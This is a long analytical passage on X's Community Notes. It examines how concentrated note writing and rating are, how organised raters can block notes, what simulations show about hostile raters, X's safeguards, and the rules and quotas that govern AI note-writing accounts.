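Twitter developed the system in the United States, where one line from left to right describes politics fairly well. To test whether it works elsewhere, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament they follow, then checked whether an account's position predicted the slant of the notes on its posts. It did so fairly well in 13 countries, with an average score of 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. The line matched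 each country's main political divide, which was not always simply left against right. In Japan and Brazil, for instance, it also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions.

This suggests that the algorithm may be combining two disagreements into one number. Two people can both be on the left while only one of them trusts public health agencies. If both approve of a note about vaccines, they have bridged a real disagreement, but an algorithm that assigns them the same number doesn't take that into account.

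Andreou and Sirivianos looked for a second dimension by hiding 2% of the ratings and testing how well different versions of the model predicted them. Adding a second position for each rater and note reduced the typical error from 0.309 to 0.290, while adding a third reduced it only to 0.289. They also estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, and found that a second position still helped predict how the same people rated notes on those subjects. The second position therefore reflects something about the raters and not just the topic.

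The meaning of the second dimension is less certain. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions, mainly because notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. They did not measure anyone's trust directly, and part of the pattern may come from differences between regions and languages.

Notes that divide raters on this second dimension rarely appear. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split raters between left and right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

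The study does not support the conclusion that X hides these notes because its algorithm has only one line. The notes also had low helpfulness scores in the two-dimensional model, so the present rule would have hidden most of them anyway, and some may simply be worse notes. But the single line obscures the reason for the low score, because it makes a note that one side of the second divide strongly supports look like one that nobody likes much.

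Adding a dimension would therefore not settle which notes to show. If X required agreement across both divides, it would publish even fewer notes, because each additional camp could block them. If agreement across either divide were enough, more notes would appear, but a group united on one question could publish notes over the objections of everyone on the other side.

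## Who writes and rates Community Notes, and who stops

X's algorithm can score only the notes people write, using the ratings people give, however many dimensions X adds to it. Writing and rating are both concentrated among relatively few contributors, but concentration among raters is the more direct route to capture because authors can't publish their notes alone.

### The authors

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) examined the roughly 1.8 million notes in X's data in July 2025. The top 10% of authors had written 58% of the notes and the top 1% had written 28%. The Gini coefficient was 0.68.

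The top 1% would still be about 2,800 people, since Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported later that year that more than 280,000 people had written at least one note. Members of the top 1% wrote roughly 180 notes each, while everyone else averaged about five. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to detect monopolies. It is the sum of the squares of each author's share of the notes. The result was about 0.0009, the same as if some 1,100 people had written equal numbers of notes. A group of ten or twenty friends could not control the supply of notes as the Croatian administrators controlled their wiki.

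Authorship within each month has also become more equal. The monthly Gini coefficient fell from above 0.6 in 2021 and 2022 to about 0.5 after late 2023. The figure for the whole period is higher partly because some authors stay for years and others leave immediately. If two people each write five notes in their first month, the Gini coefficient for that month is 0. If one then leaves and the other continues at the same rate for the rest of the year, their totals are 5 and 60, and the coefficient for the year is 0.42, even though both wrote at the same rate while active.

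Published notes come from a narrower group. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the top 1% of writers wrote 36% of all Helpful notes from 2024 to June 2026, and the top 7.5% wrote half. These figures appear to include AI accounts, which were writing a large share of notes by the end of that period. But Indicator puts the top 1%'s share at almost one third in 2024, before X admitted AI note writers, so the concentration isn't mainly due to them.

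Contributors who write more notes don't always get more of them rated Helpful. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* lists note totals for ten accounts over one period. A human contributor with the alias "beloved vine hawk" submitted 486 notes, of which 49 reached Helpful status. Another, "prodigious seawater penguin", submitted 69, of which 53 reached Helpful status.

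X assigns these bird names and doesn't let contributors describe themselves, so the public data don't show who is behind an account. In 2025, Indicator traced the most active account to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity startup that used an automated process to publish notes on posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Its founder, Alex Dulub, said the aim was to help users and make up for X's slow response to such threats. The notes may well have been useful, but anyone who used the data to study volunteers would have counted a company's automated system as the most active volunteer.

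### The raters

Nudo and colleagues examined about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people between January 2021 and December 2025. About 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings, averaging roughly 570 each, while the others averaged 35.

The Gini coefficient for ratings rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023, then was 0.79 in both 2024 and 2025. Nudo and colleagues conclude that rating has become "increasingly concentrated among a shrinking core", but their yearly figures show no increase after 2023. A yearly coefficient also can't show whether the same people do the most rating each year.

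Raters often return to posts by the same accounts. The researchers analyzed 18.2 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts that earlier research had classified as Democratic or Republican. According to the curve they fitted, someone who has given 1,000 of these ratings has covered posts by about 340 different accounts, compared with about 590 if the posts had been assigned at random. Some raters may be pursuing particular people. Others may just rate the notes they come across, since a person's feed on X repeatedly shows the same accounts.

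The same sample provides the evidence that the busiest raters are the most polarised. If a note calls a Democrat's post misleading, a rater who approves of the note gets a Republican point, and one who rejects it gets a Democratic point. For a Republican's post, the points are reversed. A rater's score is their Republican points minus their Democratic points, divided by their number of ratings. It runs from −1 (always on the Democratic side) to +1 (always on the Republican side). Someone with 29 Republican points and 11 Democratic ones scores 18 ÷ 40, or 0.45. The researchers scored only people with at least 30 ratings.

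The average score was −0.08, so the raters as a whole were fairly balanced. But they formed two camps, which were further apart among more active raters. The centres of the camps were 2.8 standard deviations apart in the least active tenth of raters and 4.2 apart in the most active tenth, which leaned Republican.

Part of this increase may be statistical. A score based on 30 ratings can easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2 by chance, which makes the camps harder to tell apart. Scores based on 3,000 ratings are much more precise, so the camps would look more distinct among busy raters even if their opinions were no stronger.

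An extreme score also doesn't show that someone rates unfairly. A person who sees mostly Democrats' posts and correctly approves every accurate note on them scores +1. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for bias. To measure bias directly, they would have needed to know which notes were accurate and then check whether raters were stricter about notes that criticised their own side.

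De and colleagues found a similar association using the viewpoints that X's algorithm assigns to raters. People who rated collaborative notes, which Grok drafts, had given 936 ratings on average, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and they split more clearly into two camps. But when Grok adopted a suggestion, the note's helpfulness score tended to rise more if the person who made it had rated more collaborative notes than most, and less if that person had an extreme viewpoint. Excluding the busiest raters could therefore remove some of the most useful ones.

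### Removing the busiest raters

Nudo and colleagues reran X's code without the 10 most active raters, then without the top 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. They also lifted the two-week lock on notes' statuses so that every status could change.

With all raters included, 152,565 notes had Helpful status. Without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of these, or 3%, lost that status because the algorithm no longer found enough agreement. Another 7,768 notes stopped being Not Helpful. The 4,587 notes are a small share of all Helpful notes, but they average about 460 shown notes for each of the ten raters, which is a lot of influence for individual volunteers.

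The researchers compared the larger removals using Jaccard similarity, the number of notes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. When they removed 10,000 raters, the similarity apparently fell to 69% for Not Helpful notes, the most affected group. If the two sets were about the same size, roughly 82 of every 100 notes in each were also in the other.

The paper describes these 10,000 people as about 0.007% of all raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8%. The researchers appear to have calculated the fraction correctly, as 0.0077, and then added a percent sign without multiplying by 100. All their percentages for the removed groups are therefore a hundred times too small. For example, the ten most active raters are about 0.0008% of the total, not 0.000008%.

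The 10,000 most active raters are about 0.8% of all raters, but they provide much more than 0.8% of the ratings. If the top 20% of raters average 570 ratings each, the top 10,000 must average at least that many, or at least 3% of all ratings. Their true share is probably several times higher, because activity is very uneven even among the busiest raters.

Nudo and colleagues conclude from these results that Community Notes is "structurally unstable". To support that conclusion, they would need to compare these results with the effect of removing the same number of ratings at random, and they did not report such a comparison. Any system with a fixed threshold will reverse some close decisions when it loses data. For example, a note with exactly ten ratings may fall below the practical minimum whichever rating is removed. If random deletions changed nearly as many notes, the cause would be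 a general shortage of ratings, whereas a much smaller effect would mean that the busiest raters have a special influence.

Even that comparison would not show whether their influence came from their politics or their activity, because the most active raters were also the most polarised. Researchers could remove equally active people with moderate scores and see whether the effect was smaller. They could also run the code twice on the same data, since an algorithm that starts from rough guesses may not produce exactly the same result each time.

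The experiment also doesn't show whether the busiest raters made the results worse. Many of the 4,587 notes may have been accurate corrections that reached the public only because these ten people rated them. Fact-checking a random sample of the notes that changed status would help settle this.

### The privileges of top writers

X gives some authors a formal advantage by making them "top writers". According to Miller and colleagues, an author needs at least ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones, and this difference must be at least 4% of all the notes the author has written. An author with 200 notes, of which 18 are Helpful and 6 Not Helpful, qualifies because the difference is 12, or 6% of the total.

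Only 3.5% of the human authors active in June 2026 met these criteria, or roughly 1,400 people based on the 40,000 or so who write in a typical month. Of the notes written since 2024 that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues examined, 9.4% were Helpful and about 3.5% Not Helpful, a difference of 5.9 percentage points, so the 4% requirement isn't especially hard to meet. But at that rate an author would need to write about 170 notes to have ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones, and most people write far fewer. Top-writer status therefore depends at least as much on persistence as on accuracy.

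According to X's 2024 documentation, users' requests for notes go to top writers, who also get a separate timeline of the requested posts. A top writer who flags a post can also prompt Grok to draft a collaborative note for it.

Their notes also get priority in the alerts that ask contributors for ratings, which may be more valuable. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes still at "Needs More Ratings" have fewer than ten ratings, the practical minimum for becoming Helpful. For these notes, reaching more raters could matter as much as good writing. X's *Needs Your Help ranking* described in 2024 how the company selects notes for the alerts and for a special tab. The criteria include whether the writer has a good record, how recent the post is, how many likes and reposts it will probably receive, and how the first raters judged the note.

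An early lead can therefore sustain itself. An author with a good record gets more ratings, which give the next note a better chance of becoming Helpful and improving that record. A newcomer with an equally good note may wait longer for ratings. But extra ratings can also count against a bad note, and X sends the alerts to randomly selected contributors, so top writers can't choose their raters.

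Some evidence suggests that these writers deserve the attention. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that when top contributors responded to requests, raters judged their notes more helpful and less polarised than other notes. The researchers attribute part of the difference to which posts top contributors chose to correct. A fair test would give top writers and newcomers the same posts, hide the writers' records, and show each note to the same number of raters.

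### Authors who leave

For most of the programme's first two years, fewer than 1,000 people a month wrote at least one note. That number passed 20,000 by the end of 2023 as X opened Community Notes to more countries, and settled at around 40,000 in the second half of 2024. Since then, X has had no large new group of countries from which to recruit replacements for authors who leave.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues grouped authors by when they wrote their first note and checked how many were still writing a year later.

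| First note | Still writing a year later |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 46% |
| Second half of 2023 | 40% |
| First half of 2024 | 34% |
| Second half of 2024 | 31% |

Of the people who started writing notes in the first half of 2023, 29% were still writing two years later. According to Indicator, the share of new authors who wrote a second note within four months of their first fell from 67% for those who started in January 2024 to 54% for those who started in February 2025.

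These rates look high compared with Wikipedia's after 2007, when 12–15% of newcomers remained after a year, but the table probably omits many people who left before they could write a note. Anyone can edit Wikipedia on impulse, while Community Notes authors must first wait for admission and rate enough notes to earn the right to write.

The decline between groups may have occurred because later groups contain more casual contributors, not because the programme treats new authors worse than before. The first people to join a volunteer project are often the keenest. The trend also varies by language. While the number of authors fell worldwide in 2025, the average number writing in Japanese grew by 8%, according to Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan*. Japanese authors were also unusually common among the most prolific contributors and much more likely than average to have their notes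 rated Helpful.

### Does publication keep authors writing?

Most authors have most of their notes go unpublished, which seems like a good reason to stop writing them. According to Indicator, the share of notes that reached Helpful status fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. But comparing successful and unsuccessful authors would not show that failure drives people away, because better or more committed authors may be more likely both to succeed and to stay.

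Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tried to get around this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Two writers' first notes that score 0.38 and 0.42, on either side of X's 0.4 threshold, are probably of similar quality, but X usually publishes only the second. If its writer is more likely to write again, publication may be the reason. The full sample contained 134,525 first notes written between January 2024 and June 2026. About 72% of their writers wrote at least one more.

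The researchers could calculate only each note's final score, and a note that finished below the 0.4 threshold might have been above it earlier. X also keeps a published note up if its score slips to 0.39, so they excluded notes within 0.01 of the threshold. Fewer than half of the notes that finished between 0.35 and 0.38 had ever been public, compared with more than 90% of those between 0.40 and 0.42. Crossing the threshold made publication much more likely but did not fully determine it, and the main estimate adjusts for this.

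Publishing a first note raises the chance of a second by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 69%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5 points, so the data are compatible with a large increase, no effect or a slight decrease. A simpler analysis gave an increase of about 3 points, which was also not statistically significant.

As a check, the researchers looked for jumps at scores where a note's status doesn't change. Without the adjustment for earlier publication, they estimated changes of −2.0 points at 0.30, −1.9 at 0.35 and +3.2 at 0.45, compared with +5.0 at the real threshold. The largest change is at the real threshold, as expected if publication matters, but none of the four is statistically significant.

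Using final scores creates another problem because many more people see a note once it is public, and their ratings may raise or lower its score. Publication can therefore affect which side of the threshold a note ends up on, which makes the note authors on the two sides less comparable. Using scores from the moment of each decision would solve this, but recalculating them requires far more computing power than the researchers had.

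An earlier version of the study found a clearer effect. Alexios Mantzarlis, one of its authors, wrote in Indicator that having a first note published made contributors 5% more likely to write another, which appeared to confirm that publication encourages people to continue. Nudo and colleagues cite that version for the claim that contributors whose notes are rarely published are less likely to stay active. The revised study doesn't support that claim, and its authors now call any positive effect unclear.

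During a short outage in May 2025, X showed no notes at all, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Some people may have stopped because nobody could see their work. Those who carried on either didn't notice the outage or had other reasons to write. A few heavy contributors told Mantzarlis that they mostly wanted to make the internet slightly better.

The study also covers only first notes. Twenty rejections in a row could matter a great deal to a new author, even if one matters little.

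### Meta's figures

Much less is known about Meta's version. In September 2026, the company said that its US programme had more than 1.4 million contributors, who had written over 50,000 notes in a year and a half. It also said that more than 200 million people had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, treats the 50,000 as published notes and calculates that there was only about one for every 28 contributors.

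Meta's ratio, which Mündges regards as a warning sign, works out to about 0.024 published notes per contributor per year. X's is about the same, based on the 152,565 Helpful notes in the baseline of Nudo and colleagues' experiment, divided among 1.3 million raters over nearly five years. The comparison is rough because many of X's contributors joined late in that period and the two companies may count contributors differently. Still, it gives no reason to think that Meta's volunteers are unusually inactive.

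The number of notes Meta publishes seems to be growing. Its total averages about 90 a day, but Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, reports that a spokesperson gave a current average of 240. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 published notes from the month before the November 2026 US midterm elections, or about 210 a day.

Collecting the notes was difficult because Meta publishes only a page linking to about 40 Helpful notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis found that the page drew on a data feed that appeared to contain all the Helpful notes from that period. The feed did not include notes that raters had rejected or ignored.

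Outsiders therefore can't calculate a Gini coefficient for Meta's raters, follow its authors from year to year or rerun its decisions with the most active people excluded. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, said in March 2026 that the company had promised to release data "on par" with X's. The Board took this to include the text of notes, their ratings and status histories, and records of who had enrolled. When Mantzarlis asked about these plans in November, Meta declined to comment.

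Meta has begun testing the system in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Independent fact-checking continues there, and no notes will be public during the test. Mündges points out that Meta did not state in its announcement how concentrated contributions would have to be among contributors before it would step in.

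## How organised raters can block a note

A group needs approval from people who usually disagree with it to publish a note on X, but its own members are enough to block one. They can reject the note without pretending to hold anyone else's views.

### Why blocking takes less than publishing

Note A, in the earlier example, scored 0.63 because four of the five raters in each camp approved of it. Suppose ten more people from the second camp now reject it. That camp's approval falls from four in five (80%) to four in fifteen (27%), and the equations become:

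0.17 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.80 and 0.17 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.27

The solution gives the note a helpfulness score of iₙ ≈ 0.36, which is below 0.4, so the note stays hidden even though its slant, fₙ ≈ 0.27, is still within the limit of 0.5. Seven rejections would have been enough to keep it hidden.

Ten equally loyal supporters can't do the reverse and get a note shown. If four of the five raters in the first camp approve of another note and all five in the second reject it, the note scores 0.23. Ten more approvals from the first camp raise the score only to 0.30, and no number of them could raise it above 0.33.

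Note A's supporters can counter this at first, since three more approvals from the first camp would lift the score just above 0.4 again. But once fewer than 14% of the second camp's raters approve, the score stays below 0.4 even if everyone in the first camp approves, and only more approvals from the second camp can raise it.

A group with accounts in both camps could also get notes published by faking agreement. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, tested this on copies of X's data. In the core scoring model, fewer than ten ratings could move as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. But fewer than ten ratings could not lift any note bad enough to count as Not Helpful, and the accounts would first need rating histories that placed them in opposite camps, which blocking a note does not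 require.

The same study found that a few hostile ratings could bring many displayed notes below the threshold. It warns against applying the exact numbers to X, whose full system has other checks. Some of these make removal harder, but others may make it easier, such as a rule that raises the threshold for notes with many specific complaints.

A hostile rating can occasionally raise a note's helpfulness score. With the values assigned to each rater held fixed, scoring a note amounts to plotting its ratings against the raters' viewpoints and drawing a straight line through the points. The score is the line's height at the middle of the viewpoint scale. If all the raters so far are on one side and approve of the note, an "unhelpful" rating from someone further out on that side tilts the line and can raise its height at the middle.

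### How many hostile raters the system can withstand

X's data don't show which raters are honest or which notes deserve to appear, so in November 2025 Truong and colleagues simulated both. They created 20,000 notes, each with a true helpfulness and slant, and 10,750 raters, each with a true leniency and viewpoint. These raters produced about 1.84 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X. The researchers then ran X's algorithm and compared the notes it published with those it should have published given the true values.

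They measured two main kinds of error. The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish. The pollution rate is the share of published notes that are not truly helpful. If 100 notes are truly helpful, and the algorithm publishes 60 of them along with 20 that are not, the suppression rate is 40% and the pollution rate is 25%.

Many good notes can fail even when every rater is honest. Suppression was only 1.3% in a small test where everyone rated every note, but it was around 40% with ratings as sparse as X's, and it passed 80% when raters differed widely in leniency.

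The simulated bad raters answered honestly except on notes that deserved to appear, where they reversed their likely answers, so that "helpful" became "not helpful". In one version, they did this to all such notes, without coordinating. When they made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes (100% suppression), and every note it published was unhelpful (100% pollution).

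In another version, the bad raters attacked only helpful notes with a particular slant, as partisans might to protect their own side's posts. Truong and colleagues call these raters coordinated, though raters who share a target could do this without planning together. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed every helpful note in the targeted group, while the other notes appeared as before. This threshold is higher than 12%, probably because these raters attack only about half of the helpful notes.

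Bias among the honest raters reduced the share of bad raters needed to suppress notes. The researchers varied how polarised raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side or the other side. In the worst combination, coordinated bad raters making up only about 5% of the total could suppress 90% of the notes they targeted.

### Why the rater filter fails

X's filter is supposed to remove people like this by excluding raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than about two-thirds of the time. Suppose two people each rate the same 30 notes, of which 12 deserve Helpful status and 18 deserve Not Helpful. The honest one rates all 30 correctly, while the bad one votes them all down.

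If the algorithm gets every note right, the honest rater matches all 30 outcomes and the bad rater matches 18, or 60%, so the filter removes the bad rater. If enough bad raters push six of the good notes to Not Helpful, both raters match 24 outcomes and the filter treats them the same. If all 12 good notes end up Not Helpful, the bad rater matches all 30 outcomes and the filter removes the honest one.

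In the simulations, the filter caught almost all the uncoordinated bad raters until their share approached 12%, then stopped working. It did worse against coordinated ones. Even when it removed a good portion of them, most of the raters it removed were honest. Turning the filter off made little difference to the results.

According to X's documentation of *contributor scores*, ratings given after a note's first verdict usually don't affect the rater's own record, but they still count towards the note's status. This leaves another gap in the real filter, because people can generally vote down a note already on display without harming their own record under this rule.

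### What the simulations leave out

The percentages are not estimates of how many people it would take to disable Community Notes. On a platform with 1.3 million raters, 12% would be about 156,000 people, and nobody has found a hostile group near that size. But the simulation assigned bad raters at random, so they were no more active than other raters. Nudo and colleagues found that real ratings are concentrated among far fewer people, so a smaller number of very active raters could have the same effect.

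The simulated bad raters also spread across the notes at random, so a group that made up 12% of raters would give only two or three of a note's 20 ratings. A real campaign can send ten people to one note. The simulation therefore overstates how many people a campaign needs to block a few chosen notes, and provides little evidence on whether anyone could block thousands.

The results also depend on an assumed scale of helpfulness. A simulated note with a true score of 0.41 counts as helpful and one with 0.39 does not, although readers would hardly notice the difference. Without bad raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those that should have appeared, so many of the wrongly published notes must have scored just below the cutoff. When 25% of raters were bad and coordinated, the targeted notes that appeared were 55% less helpful than they should have been,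 a difference readers would probably notice.

### Notes that disappear after publication

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 13,202 (30.2%) later lost Helpful status and disappeared from public view. The odds of disappearing were about 18% higher for notes on political posts, 17% higher for those on health posts and 22% higher for those on posts by verified accounts. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors disappeared more often than those on posts by right-leaning authors.

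The researchers compared each note's ratings in the four hours before it appeared and the four hours after. The number of ratings immediately rose by 39% on average. It rose by 90% for notes that later disappeared, compared with 17% for notes that stayed up. Most of the extra ratings were favourable, even for the notes that disappeared.

The explanation seems to be who gave the unfavourable ratings. Chuai and colleagues used past ratings to identify people who usually agreed or disagreed with each note's author. After a note was displayed, the first group became more supportive and the second more hostile, especially towards notes that later disappeared. People who usually disagreed with the author gave only 8% of the ratings in this period, but a bridging algorithm gives their objections great weight.

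On notes that later disappeared, the balance of approvals over rejections from these opponents fell by an average of 0.083 per quarter of an hour, or slightly more than one extra net rejection in four hours. That doesn't look like a mass campaign against the typical note, though the average doesn't rule out that a few notes attracted many hostile raters at once.

When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ratings opponents gave after the notes were displayed, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially. This shows whose ratings lowered the scores, but removing opponents' ratings would raise the score of almost any note. The researchers conclude that notes disappear less because of their quality than because of polarised or strategic rating. They examined the quality of the websites the notes cited, but not whether the notes were accurate.

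Some notes would have lost Helpful status even without hostile raters. A note can reach the threshold through a lucky run of early ratings, then fall below it as more people rate the note. Losing the status can also be a sign that the system is working. Selvam and colleagues point out that publicity brings in ratings that can remove a bad note, including one that a campaign managed to publish.

Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation in their data. Ten Democrats who independently dislike a note can leave the same ratings as ten who agreed in a private chat to vote it down. Organisers' messages, or the same accounts repeatedly acting together, are stronger evidence of organisation.

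### Documented campaigns

Some organisers have made their requests in public. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked subscribers to vote down a note on one of its X posts, and the note lost its status within about a day. The note was a justified correction. It had challenged a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine, for which there is no credible evidence. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another called The General.

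The appeals prove intent, which the rating data alone could not. They don't show how many of the channel's subscribers were Community Notes contributors or how many of those acted on the request. Researchers could check whether rejections surged just after each appeal and whether they came from the same raters each time.

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* used repeated behavior to identify five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British general election to protect 84 posts by then prime minister Rishi Sunak and others tied to the Conservative Party. The accounts voted down 97% of the corrective notes on these posts. They also wrote notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost only during the election.

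An unusually high proportion of the notes they targeted lost Helpful status. Five people could plausibly have changed the status of a note with a modest lead. Five extra rejections would lower Note A only to 0.43, leaving it on display. But if only three of the second camp's original five raters had approved, the note would have started at 0.53, and the same five rejections would have lowered it to 0.38, too low to stay on display.

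Other people probably voted against these notes too, since posts by party leaders attract partisans during an election. Comparing these notes with notes on similar Labour posts would better show how much the five accounts achieved. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and one person may have controlled several. It also found that the group's arguments were not always wrong and that its attempts sometimes failed. The case is therefore good evidence of organised blocking, but it does not show that the group controlled the outcome.

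The other side of politics faces accusations as well. The Federalist, a conservative American outlet, published *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* shortly before the 2024 presidential election. The article cites a user of the Harris campaign's Discord server who wanted volunteers to swarm X and block unwelcome notes. A partisan outlet's account of a stated aim is much weaker evidence than a record of the votes.

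These cases don't show how common organised blocking is, and neither does counting missing notes. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the November midterm elections. As with the unseen notes from the 2024 election, this figure doesn't show why the notes were missing.

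### X's response

X did not answer questions from CJR or Indicator about these campaigns. Its owner, Elon Musk, had already said that Community Notes were "being gamed", as Indicator (2025) reported that February. In May, X released what it called a robustness update, according to BetaNews' *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). The update extended X's detection of coordinated contributors to cover coordination between note writers and raters.

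Social Media Today interprets this as protection against organised voting both for and against notes. X itself says only that the system stops suspicious ratings "from contributing to notes achieving helpful status", which describes a defence against publishing a bad note but not against blocking a good one.

Most of the other safeguards that Selvam and colleagues describe have the same limitation. X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and if the new score is too low, the note must gather more ratings. A note also needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint line. More recently, X has begun comparing a note's overall score with its score among contributors whom X asked for ratings, and it withholds the note if the two differ too much.

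These checks can keep a note hidden, but none can restore a good note that a campaign has voted down. X's detection system sometimes discards suspicious ratings, which could help such a note if it discards coordinated rejections too. X also lets some displayed notes stay up with scores slightly below 0.4, which gives them a little protection. With that margin, a hostile camp would need eight rejections instead of seven to hide Note A.

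## AI note writers and the platform's own accounts

An organised group of raters can target only a few notes at a time, whereas an AI note writer with a good record can submit 500 new notes a day. X opened Community Notes to these automated accounts on the principle that AI would supply notes and people would judge them. X announced the plan in July 2025 with the words "Humans still in charge", quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). By September 2026, accounts run by X were writing most of the notes the public saw.

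### How an AI account earns the right to write

An operator needs an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and isn't already a Community Notes contributor. The account connects to a programming interface that supplies posts that may need a note and accepts proposed notes.

Miller and colleagues describe three automated checks that the account must pass before raters see any of its work. The checks cover its 50 most recent test notes, and none of them tests whether a note is true. At least 95% of the notes must have working web links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past notes and ratings. It predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claim without adding an opinion. At least 15 of the 50 notes must score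 higher than the bottom fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 15 may score as low as the bottom twentieth.

Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 published notes for raters, and 19 of those are still active. Only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. The rest of the accounts that didn't publish either never submitted 50 test notes or passed and then published nothing. Admission is therefore not the main obstacle for a new operator.

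### A quota that rises steeply with success

Once admitted, an account has a daily quota, which depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) ÷ all counted notes

X calculates this over the last 14 days, leaving out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, and again over the last 100 notes, leaving none out. It uses the higher figure.

An account with 200 counted notes, of which 30 became Helpful and 10 Not Helpful, has a hit rate of (30 − 10) ÷ 200, or 10%, and can submit 50 notes a day. If 50 notes had become Helpful instead of 30, the hit rate would be (50 − 10) ÷ 200, or 20%, and the account could submit 500 notes a day, the maximum.

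| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Daily surplus of Helpful over Not Helpful notes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

The last column is based on the assumptions that the account uses its whole quota and that every note counts. Under those assumptions, an account that is twice as successful per note contributes twenty times as much overall.

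The steep scale protects the volunteer raters' limited time. Among counted notes, human writers average 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, and the difference gives them a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI account with that record would normally be allowed to write five notes a day.

The scale also favours established accounts. An account that has submitted fewer than 20 notes can write ten a day. After that, its quota can't exceed five times the average number of notes it wrote per day over the past month. A newcomer that has averaged ten a day and reaches a 20% hit rate can therefore submit 50 notes a day, while an established account with the same hit rate can submit 500. The newcomer can catch up as its average rises, and the delay stops an account from flooding the system after a lucky start. The quota falls much faster than it rises. An account drops to five notes a day if three of its last five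 verdicts are Not Helpful, and to two if eight of its last ten are.

### Wider feeds for accounts with good records

People can write a note on any post, but AI accounts choose from four feeds that X compiles from users' requests for notes and other signs that a post may be misleading. The table shows each feed's size and speed in June 2026, and how many of the posts that received a Helpful note from a human writer also appeared in that feed.

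| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a Helpful human note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% |

New accounts can use only the Small feed. The next two feeds require at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% of notes rated Not Helpful. For the XXL feed, an account also needs at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones in the last 90 days. An account that stays at a 5% hit rate can't meet this requirement, because 15 notes a day for 90 days would give it a surplus of about 68 at most. An account with a 10% hit rate could meet it in 20 days.

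The reward is mostly earlier access to posts. A post usually reaches the XXL feed hours before it has enough requests to reach the Small feed, and a note written earlier has more time to collect the ratings it needs.

The same surplus of 100 gives an account access to live ratings of its own notes, grouped by the raters' viewpoints. Everyone else has to wait 48 hours for X's public data. With live ratings, an operator can delete a failing note before it becomes Not Helpful. The deleted note still counts in the total but is no longer subtracted from the Helpful notes. If the account with 30 Helpful notes and 10 Not Helpful ones had deleted those 10 in time, its hit rate would have been 15% instead of 10%, and its quota 200 notes a day instead of 50. Deletion also saves raters time on bad notes, so X has good reason to encourage it, but only accounts that are already successful get live ratings.

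### From a few bots to half of all visible notes

About 80 days after AI accounts began writing notes, one called "zesty walnut grackle" had more Helpful notes than any other contributor, 174 out of 1,143, according to Indicator. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* counted eight AI accounts that wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. In its weekly *Briefing*, Indicator put the AI share at about 23% when it launched a public tracker, and predicted that the share would reach 50% by December 2026. The tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows a peak of almost 59% on 5 May, though this includes collaborative notes.

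In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes. Indicator described the people gaining this power as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", a natural assumption because academics and independent developers had talked openly about their bots.

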